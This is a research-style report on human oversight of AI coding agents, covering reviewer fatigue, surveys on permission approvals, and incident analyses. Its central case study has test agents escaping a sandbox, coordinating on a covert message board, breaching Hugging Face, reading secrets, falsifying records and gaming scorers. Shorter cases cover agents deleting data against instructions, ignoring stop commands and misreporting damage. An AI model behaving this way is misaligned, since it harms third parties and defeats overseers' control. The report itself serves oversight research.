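The experiments with known faults suggest that both processes occur. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, while Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The tasks differed in many ways, but it seems important that the programmers learned which of their judgements had been wrong, while nothing in the published account suggests that the testers did.

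If reviewers need feedback to improve, an organisation should not expect experience alone to improve them. Yu and colleagues suggest that teams show reviewers how their approval rate has changed alongside the defects later found in the code, rotate reviewers, and recheck long runs of approvals. They did not test any of these measures.

### Measurements that would separate the two

The most direct test would be for a company to plant harmless defects in a small fraction of pull requests and compare the share each reviewer catches early on with the share she catches later. If she reads less but still catches the same share, she has learned where to look. A falling share means her scrutiny has declined, regardless of any change in the quality of the agent's code.

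With about 100 defects in early reviews and 100 in late ones, the test would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share of defects that reviewers catch. Detecting a fall from 60 to 50 per cent with the same probability would take nearly 400 of each. The early and late defects also have to be equally hard to find, so the company could prepare one set and randomly assign each defect to an early or late review.

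Reviewers who know about planted defects may become more alert, so the test should not be the only measure. A company could also ask independent programmers to re-examine a random sample of approved code, without telling them when it was approved or by whom. If they find more serious faults in recently approved code, either the agent has become worse or reviewers now catch fewer faults. If they examine the original submissions that reviewers sent back as well, they can estimate how the quality of the agent's code before review has changed over time.

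Logs of how long a reviewer had each file open would also help. Yu and colleagues measured how long a pull request waited, which is a less direct measure of reading. A reviewer who is learning should come to spend less time on routine files and at least as much on code that handles payments or permissions, while one who has stopped looking will probably spend less time on both. An open file doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, so these logs are most informative alongside known defects.

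A model update can also be used to test whether reviewers trust an agent out of habit. When a company replaces the model behind an agent, the reviewers' past experience becomes less relevant, so reviewers whose trust is well-founded should check more closely for a while. The company could give the new model to some randomly chosen teams first and compare how much reviewers read in teams with and without it. If reviewers don't read more even when the new model makes more errors, they are probably relying on habit.

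Similar tests would work for interruptions. An independent team could identify overreach in the logs of auto-approved sessions and count how often the user stopped the agent before it did damage. This would make the 9 per cent interruption rate much easier to interpret, because how effectively an experienced user supervises the agent depends on how much of the overreach they stop, not how often they interrupt.

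## Interviews and surveys with people who oversee agents

A log can show that someone approved a command, but not whether they read it or why they approved it. In three studies published in 2026, researchers asked people who oversee coding agents about both.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Nearly all of them used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, because developers at other firms hesitated to discuss confidential work.

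Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, focused on permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners in five countries between June and August 2026, then built a survey from the recurring answers. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions. A survey built from interview answers can measure how common those answers are but is unlikely to reveal new ones.

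Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about both the code agents write and the actions they take. They discarded almost two thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had finished the long questionnaire in under 13 minutes. The main results went in the same direction for respondents from social media and those from a paid survey platform.

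All three studies recruited volunteers who already use agents, so their percentages don't represent developers in general.

### Why people approve requests

About 48 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve them by default. Yet 70 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions. These answers could be consistent if people save their attention for certain requests, and 77 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Some respondents may also have overstated how careful they are.

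The interviewees complained most often about volume and time. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another pointed out that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would tell the agent to generate it, test whether it worked and ship it without reading it.

Familiarity also makes people less careful. A third of respondents said they had paid less attention to requests over time, and one interviewee stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. Usage records don't show whether people approve more requests over time because they have learned to trust the agent or because they check less carefully, and this interviewee's answer fits both explanations.

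Many people approve a request because they think it can do little damage. In the survey, 82 per cent were more likely to grant permission in a controlled environment, and 98 per cent were more likely to grant read-only access. Read-only access can still cause harm, because an agent can read a password file or a web page with a planted instruction. Sixty-two per cent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but a request to read a folder may not show whether the folder contains any.

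Some also rely on being able to undo mistakes. One interviewee uses backups and Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's errors. This is sensible as long as the backups work. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each request state whether the action can be reversed, and how.

People who oversee agents react differently to unfamiliar material. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees became more cautious when a request contained a command they didn't know, but one of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees said of agents using unfamiliar libraries, "I usually will have to trust the model." The difference may arise because the first study asked about approving a step and the second about judging finished work. Caution does little good if the person has neither the knowledge to judge the command nor the time to look it up.

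Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a tool that learns from past approvals should not treat them as a preference for automatic approval.

### Shortcuts for reviewing finished work

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use when they review an agent's output. One is to judge the plan and assume the agent followed it. One developer said, "I don't care what it does in between." Developers who spent time writing a plan with the agent have some reason to rely on it, but interviewees complained that agents ignore instructions and forget earlier decisions. A plan can also look reasonable when the result is wrong, as in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' test of flowcharts.

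Another shortcut is to treat passing tests as proof that the code is correct. One developer thought nobody would need to read the code if the tests were good enough and people reviewed them and took full responsibility for them. Those conditions are hard to meet, especially if the agent also writes the tests. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the silent defects passed the supplied checks by design. Only 38 per cent of Wu and colleagues' respondents used automated tests when reviewing agents' code, fewer than these interviews might suggest, while 56 per cent inspected the changes directly.

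Developers also skim function names, the agent's summary or its stated reasons, and some ask the agent to draw a diagram of what the code does. Skimming can reveal a missing component, but a summary or diagram from the agent may repeat a mistake the agent made.

The last shortcut is to trust the agent on unfamiliar work. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gives the same prompt to two agents and feels more confident when the answers agree. Models tend to make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

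Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to a workload that nobody could review in full. That view is reasonable for ordinary errors, because broken code often fails a test. The shortcuts offer much less protection against a planted instruction or an agent's overreach, since code that copies customer data elsewhere can pass every test of its intended function. The study did not measure how many faults each shortcut let through, so it does not show which shortcuts are worth keeping.

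### Oversight before and after a request

Much of the work of oversight does not appear in approval statistics. Before an agent starts, some developers write standing instructions or list things it may never delete. They also draft plans with the agent and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. Dhanorkar and colleagues count this preparation as oversight when its purpose is to prevent failures. Practice varied widely among their interviewees. One kept a list of forbidden deletions, while another had barely changed the default settings.

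The three studies agree that people set limits and check results, but differ on how much they watch.

| Oversight work | Dhanorkar and colleagues, interviews | Salerno and colleagues, survey | Wu and colleagues, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | All saw the need, but some kept the defaults | 51% | 53% restrict access |
| Watching and stepping in | Rare | 69% | 57% |
| Checking finished work | The form they discussed most | 52% check the result at the end | 52% carefully review most or all code |
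| Reading or keeping records | Mostly quick glances | 67% check reasoning or logs | 20% log or audit actions |

The interviews and surveys may disagree about watching agents because the work was different. In 2025, the interviewees mostly gave agents small tasks that took a minute or less, so there was little to watch. The surveys came a year later, when agents could work for longer. The percentages also measure how many people ever step in, not how often they do, so they are compatible with the Claude Code records, in which even experienced users interrupted only about 9 per cent of turns.

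Intervening does not always work. One developer found that an agent rarely recovered after a correction, so they stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Others said they had to review the whole change again after each fix, because the agent might have altered something else. A change that needs three rounds of fixes therefore takes four reviews, and a staffing estimate that assumes one review will be far too low.

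The figures for records differ partly because respondents were asked different questions. Reading through an agent's reasoning to understand its work is less demanding than keeping a log and auditing it, and 42 per cent of Salerno and colleagues' respondents sometimes cut even that reading short or skip it. But 58 per cent wanted lasting records or audit logs, so part of the problem may be that current tools make auditing difficult.

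Wu and colleagues surveyed developers, so their 20 per cent is not the share of companies that audit their agents. A firm's security team may read logs that its developers never open. Respondents also rated the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Autonomy seems to depend more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that teams agree on permissions.

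### Careful about code, less careful about actions

Code review and approval of actions protect against different harms. If an agent reads a password file and sends its contents elsewhere while fixing a bug, the finished code may show no sign of it. Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both kinds of check.

Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67 per cent did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside services.

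A quick approval may be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk, so these answers don't prove negligence. But people who review code carefully evidently don't always take the same care when approving an agent's actions. People who granted more autonomy also tended to approve without close review more often, and they didn't compensate by using more safeguards.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people review actions more closely either. Among respondents who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. This might be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more requests. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but that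 adjustment doesn't account for how many requests they receive in a day.

Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing a change gives people something concrete to judge, and propose that approval requests show which files an action will affect. This is untested, and people who inspect changes may be more careful in general.

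Supervision is also tiring. Although 83 per cent of respondents said agents reduced their workload, 63 per cent found at least half of the ten supervision activities in the survey very or extremely demanding. Half admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Forty-six per cent worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs, a worry close to the scapegoat problem Green describes.

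### Permitted actions outside the task

Several people interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had seen agents overreach while staying within their permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and altered a README, the introductory document of a code project.

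Broad permission makes such cases hard to prevent. In the survey, 67 per cent of respondents were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, but they can make that judgement only if the agent asks. Once the office manager has given an agent permission to delete anything on the shared drive, it can delete "exports_old" without asking whether she meant to include it.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that departures from the task trouble developers more often than dangerous commands do. Respondents had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had requested (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A permission system that sorts actions by danger alone would miss much of what people want to correct.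 However, the figures do not measure severity, and one destructive command can do more harm than many unwanted edits.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the refusals. Designers often intend agents to look for an alternative after a refusal, as in Claude Code's auto mode. But a person who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean either "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people specify which they mean.

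### Reviewing agents in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork outside software companies, in a computational biology laboratory where a team tested how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex performed ordinary research tasks. The team had set the tasks and examined the runs afterwards, so it probably had more time and better reference answers than most reviewers. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of developers, so the two works are not independent.

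In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly, then averaged across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin of error, but when the researchers checked its method, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer, so an auditor who checked only the result would have approved an unreliable method.

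Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, had a quick way to check the results. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their plotted movements don't, something has gone wrong. This check requires knowing about flies, but not reading the agent's code.

Ryo described an error that a reviewer could miss by checking only the plot. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between the two programming languages can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible. Comparing a few labels with the video would be slower but more likely to expose the shift.

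The team also debated how much of the scientific method to write into an agent's instructions. Short instructions left the agent to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, while very detailed ones risked giving it the solution. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short version, but the long version cost more to run. The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues faced a similar choice and often couldn't tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need.

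Passi and Singh conclude that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows the system's limits, can see what it is doing and can control it, so a pause button alone is not enough. To show how hard agents are to follow, they cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. They want developers to make agents' records easier to follow, and organisations to give overseers time, training and the authority to stop an agent. The laboratory cases support their account of the problem better than they support these remedies, which the team did not test.

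### Harm that overseers never noticed

People can't report harmful actions they didn't notice. Suppose one developer's agent takes ten harmful actions in a month and she notices nine, while another's takes fifty and he notices five. In a survey, she would report nearly twice as many as he would, although she missed one and he missed 45. The number of reported incidents therefore can't show what share of harmful actions people detect.

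These are also percentages of people, not of actions. Someone who often approves internet access without close review might examine most of her agent's other actions or hardly any, so these surveys can't provide a figure for coverage either.

People's claims to understand their agents need particular caution. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73 per cent said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but 63 per cent had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. In interviews, where the researchers could ask follow-up questions, almost half of the participants described only partial understanding or none. The researchers also cite an eye-tracking study in which code reviewers behaved differently from how they said they intended to.

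A third of respondents said they had become less careful about requests. Such admissions are probably more reliable than claims of care, because few people have a reason to exaggerate how little they read. The true share may therefore be higher, as Salerno and colleagues suspect.

To learn why people miss harmful requests, researchers could plant known examples in a working session and interview each person straight afterwards with the log in front of them. Someone who had approved a planted deletion could say whether she had skimmed the request, misread the command or assumed that a backup existed. Each answer suggests a different remedy: fewer requests, clearer wording, or a check that the backup works.

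## Incidents in which review or correction was tested

Published incident reports, unlike most usage logs and surveys, start from a harmful action, so investigators can work backwards and ask who could have stopped it. Most are too brief to show which condition in the chain failed, but one case from July 2026 is documented in enough detail to follow almost hour by hour.

### The breach of Hugging Face

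OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the test ran in an environment designed to keep agents off the internet. Agents running these models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

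OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, though they recognised it was outside their task.

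Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as set, and they were looking for a way to trick the scoring program. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that they opened only five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test.

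| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over a shared service | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
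| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | No intervention |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Responders began stopping the test |
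| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and went public |

### The warnings that came first

Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's responders had examined the agents' activity and knew that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised against stopping the test, and OpenAI does not explain why. A test of hacking skill produces suspicious traffic by design, so the staff may have thought the test was working normally. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

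The warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them. An internal team had seen message-board activity in late May, and responders saw it again on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. An office manager who recognises a harmful deletion can refuse it herself. In a large organisation, the person who recognises a problem often lacks the authority to stop it, so correction also depends on that person telling someone who has the authority.

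On 5 and 6 July, responders blocked the weak points they had found and removed the shared login that agents had used. Attempts to reach outside sites failed at first, but the agents found another flaw and were back on the internet less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The repair had not changed the models' readiness to look for other routes.

Hugging Face discovered the breach without knowing who was behind it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and OpenAI named its own models as the source five days after the disclosure. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its own systems, and responders recognised the connection only when they found Hugging Face credentials among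 files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had also come across OpenAI's server name while investigating, so it might eventually have traced the attack itself.

Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. During those hours, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted that night.

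Under the policy OpenAI has since adopted, monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A 30-minute limit on reviewing the 19 July alert would have stopped the test before the agents read the secrets. Such a rule will also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because most alerts about rare harm are false.

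OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the claim after learning what to look for. Its responders had already received a warning two weeks earlier, and another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

The breach provides little evidence about how well approval requests would have worked, because nobody was approving the agents' actions one by one. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that Auto-review, the reviewer agent it offers customers, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

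### What the logs allowed investigators to reconstruct

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 logged events. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company ran an open model on its own hardware because commercial providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face closed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Replacing the credentials made the stolen copies useless, but the company cannot take back any private files that were copied.

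Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. A million tokens take about 52 hours to read at 5.3 tokens a second, the average reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person nearly 40 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

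About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had also run on Sol, so the auditor shared a model with some of the agents it was auditing. One analysis agent described a deceptive code change at Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. Another missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. They found no case of Sol lying to them but could not rule it out. They say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

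Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90 per cent of the relevant agents' message-board activity. But the transcripts didn't give a time for each action, and some had gaps. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least one tool call. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, though more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

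OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, a company that relies on audits needs at least one log that its agents cannot change.

The two investigations also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. The best correction depends on the motive. Hiding the solutions better would eliminate the first motive, while removing the impossible tasks would do more to reduce the second.

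An audit during the attack could have found it with a fairly small sample. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 700 attackers were 2.3 per cent of them, and a random sample of 100 transcripts had about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one attacker. Auditors would have had more difficulty finding the attack within transcripts that take days to read.

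In six days, the investigators established what the agents had done, but they did not study how training had produced this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

### Stopping the model itself

A developer can correct every agent that runs on a model by withdrawing or retraining the model. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away the weights, the numbers that define a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Four days later, it found another version still running and shut it down.

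Responders also had to rebuild the affected systems, remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

The shutdown also limited the audit. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the outside investigators could not give it new tasks to see when it would repeat the behavior. Keeping a dangerous model available for controlled tests is risky, but without such tests it is hard to know whether retraining a successor has fixed the problem.

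In its review of the model's training, OpenAI found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant over one training run, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. An auditor who tracked only the total would have missed this rise. The model had also sometimes been rewarded for getting round the limits of its environment, so training reinforced the behaviour that responders later tried to stop.

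OpenAI now plans to penalise such behaviour during training and to set thresholds for intervening before training ends. It will also allow models to resume work case by case, with added restrictions. These measures address the cause more directly than repairing a server does, but OpenAI's August 2026 report came too early to show whether they work.

### When harm outpaces the person watching

In ordinary use, people often learn of a harmful action only after it is complete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, from July 2025, a company founder had told a coding agent from the software company Replit to make no changes, but it deleted his production database. The agent then reported that it had done so without permission. The deletion was on record and easy to recognise as harmful, but by then it could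 not be prevented. The founder's limit was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow.

A coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds, which left almost no time for anyone watching to step in.

A director of AI alignment at Meta saw her agent deleting emails from her inbox and told it to stop several times from her phone, but it carried on. She saved the rest of her inbox by ending the process from her computer, but by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A company can test for this failure in advance by trying to stop a harmless task from every device its staff would use.

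The trading firm Knight Capital offers a comparison from before AI agents. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update led its system to send millions of unintended stock orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from servers where it was working correctly, which increased the losses.

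Knight's staff were at work and knew something was wrong, but they took most of an hour to stop one system. Finding the cause can take longer than noticing the harm, so an emergency stop should not depend on a diagnosis. An automatic limit on total orders might have contained the loss even if no one understood the fault.

Wang and colleagues sorted incidents by what went wrong and by how autonomous the system was. Autonomy was low if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and high if the system worked alone between points of human involvement. Four of their categories concern detection and correction, and an incident can fall into several categories.

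| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 114 | 38 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| Affected people could not undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |

Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences, because the databases contain only incidents that the press and the public reported. Still, 54 of the 60 incidents in which people noticed the failure too late involved high autonomy, which is consistent with the idea that a more autonomous system can do more before anyone intervenes.

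### Reviews that covered only part of what an agent could do

Reviewers sometimes block an agent's action and are still harmed by the agent. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, the volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected a pull request because an AI agent had written it. The rejection kept the code out of the project, but the agent then looked up information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination. Only the agent's operator, not the maintainer, could limit what it published.

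Agents can also skip a review that an organisation believes is compulsory. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, working with an engineer's access rights, deleted and recreated part of a cloud service. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but this one went ahead without it. The service was offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, and Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards. A company that relies on a second reviewer should check that its systems block changes that the reviewer has not approved.

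At a financial firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a malicious request that looked like routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left. An auditor could use such a record to identify the affected customers and fix the weakness, but could not recover the data.

### What happened in 290 reports of file damage

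Many harmful actions by agents involve ordinary files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm.

Inadequate user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval. In 31, the approval request lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. For example, it might show a command but not the files the command would change. Some reports involved both. The model's behaviour contributed to 168 reports, and shortcomings in the program that runs the agent's commands contributed to 218.

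The 105 reports show how often review played a part when something went wrong, but not how often users refused a harmful command, so it does not follow that review fails 36 per cent of the time. The reports also suggest that the two kinds of failure need different remedies, because clearer requests could help users who read them but would not help users who had switched them off.

Zhong and colleagues also looked at what happened after the damage. Their percentages cover the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the relevant information was known.

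| After the damage | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| The agent acknowledged the harm | 21% |
| The agent gave a false account | 11% |
| The user noticed immediately | 83% |
| Recovery was easy | 31% |
| Recovery took substantial effort | 29% |
| Some or all of the data was lost for good | 40% |

A user who relied on the agent's own report would have learned about the harm in only about a fifth of these cases. Most users found out anyway, probably because a missing file or a broken program is easy to notice. But two fifths of the losses were at least partly permanent, so quick discovery often didn't help.

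The reports also raise a problem for Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on version history to undo unchecked edits inside a project. More than half of the damage was confined to the project, and some users permanently lost work they had not yet saved to that history. Reviewing edits afterwards is a reasonable substitute for approving them beforehand only if the earlier version still exists.

Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In the office example, the agent could "delete" the folder "exports_old" and finish its work while the original stayed in place. The manager would see a list of changed files, which is easier to judge than a series of commands. The system would ask for approval in advance only when the agent tried to reach sensitive files, because reading a password cannot be undone.

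Researchers built this system and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. These results show that the design preserves the chance to correct file damage, but the experiments on rare targets give reason to doubt that a tired user would notice one bad deletion in a long list of changes.

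### Why incident lists mislead in both directions

Incident lists make human review look worse than it is, because successful reviews rarely appear in them. Wang and colleagues excluded 52 candidate cases in which the agent had caused no failure or harm. That makes sense in a study of failures, but it also leaves out any case in which someone stopped the agent in time. When a manager refuses a dangerous deletion, there is little for the manager to report or the press to cover.

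Suppose agents at one company attempt 1,000 harmful actions and reviewers stop 600 of them. At another company, agents attempt 400 and reviewers stop none. Both companies suffer 400 harmful actions, so their incident lists could look identical even though only the first has useful reviewers. An outsider would need to know how many harmful actions each company's reviewers had stopped to tell them apart.

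Like survey answers, incident lists leave out harm that nobody notices. The finding that 83 per cent of users noticed file damage immediately is therefore probably too high, as a person who never misses a file will not report its loss. In 8 per cent of the reports, the affected user remained unaware and security researchers reported the problem. These cases typically involved credential theft, which leaves the original file in place.

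Public databases miss many of the incidents that people notice. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with six in both. If the two databases were compiled independently, the total number of such incidents would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, and the databases together include 30 of them. The estimate is rough because it rests on six shared cases. It is probably also too low, since both databases draw on press reports and are likely to include the same prominent incidents.

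Companies know about many more warnings than they publish. Without the Hugging Face breach, the public might never have learned that OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board in May, or that they let the test continue after the alert in June. Other developers may have similar alerts in their records, including some that staff handled well and others that they dismissed without consequences.
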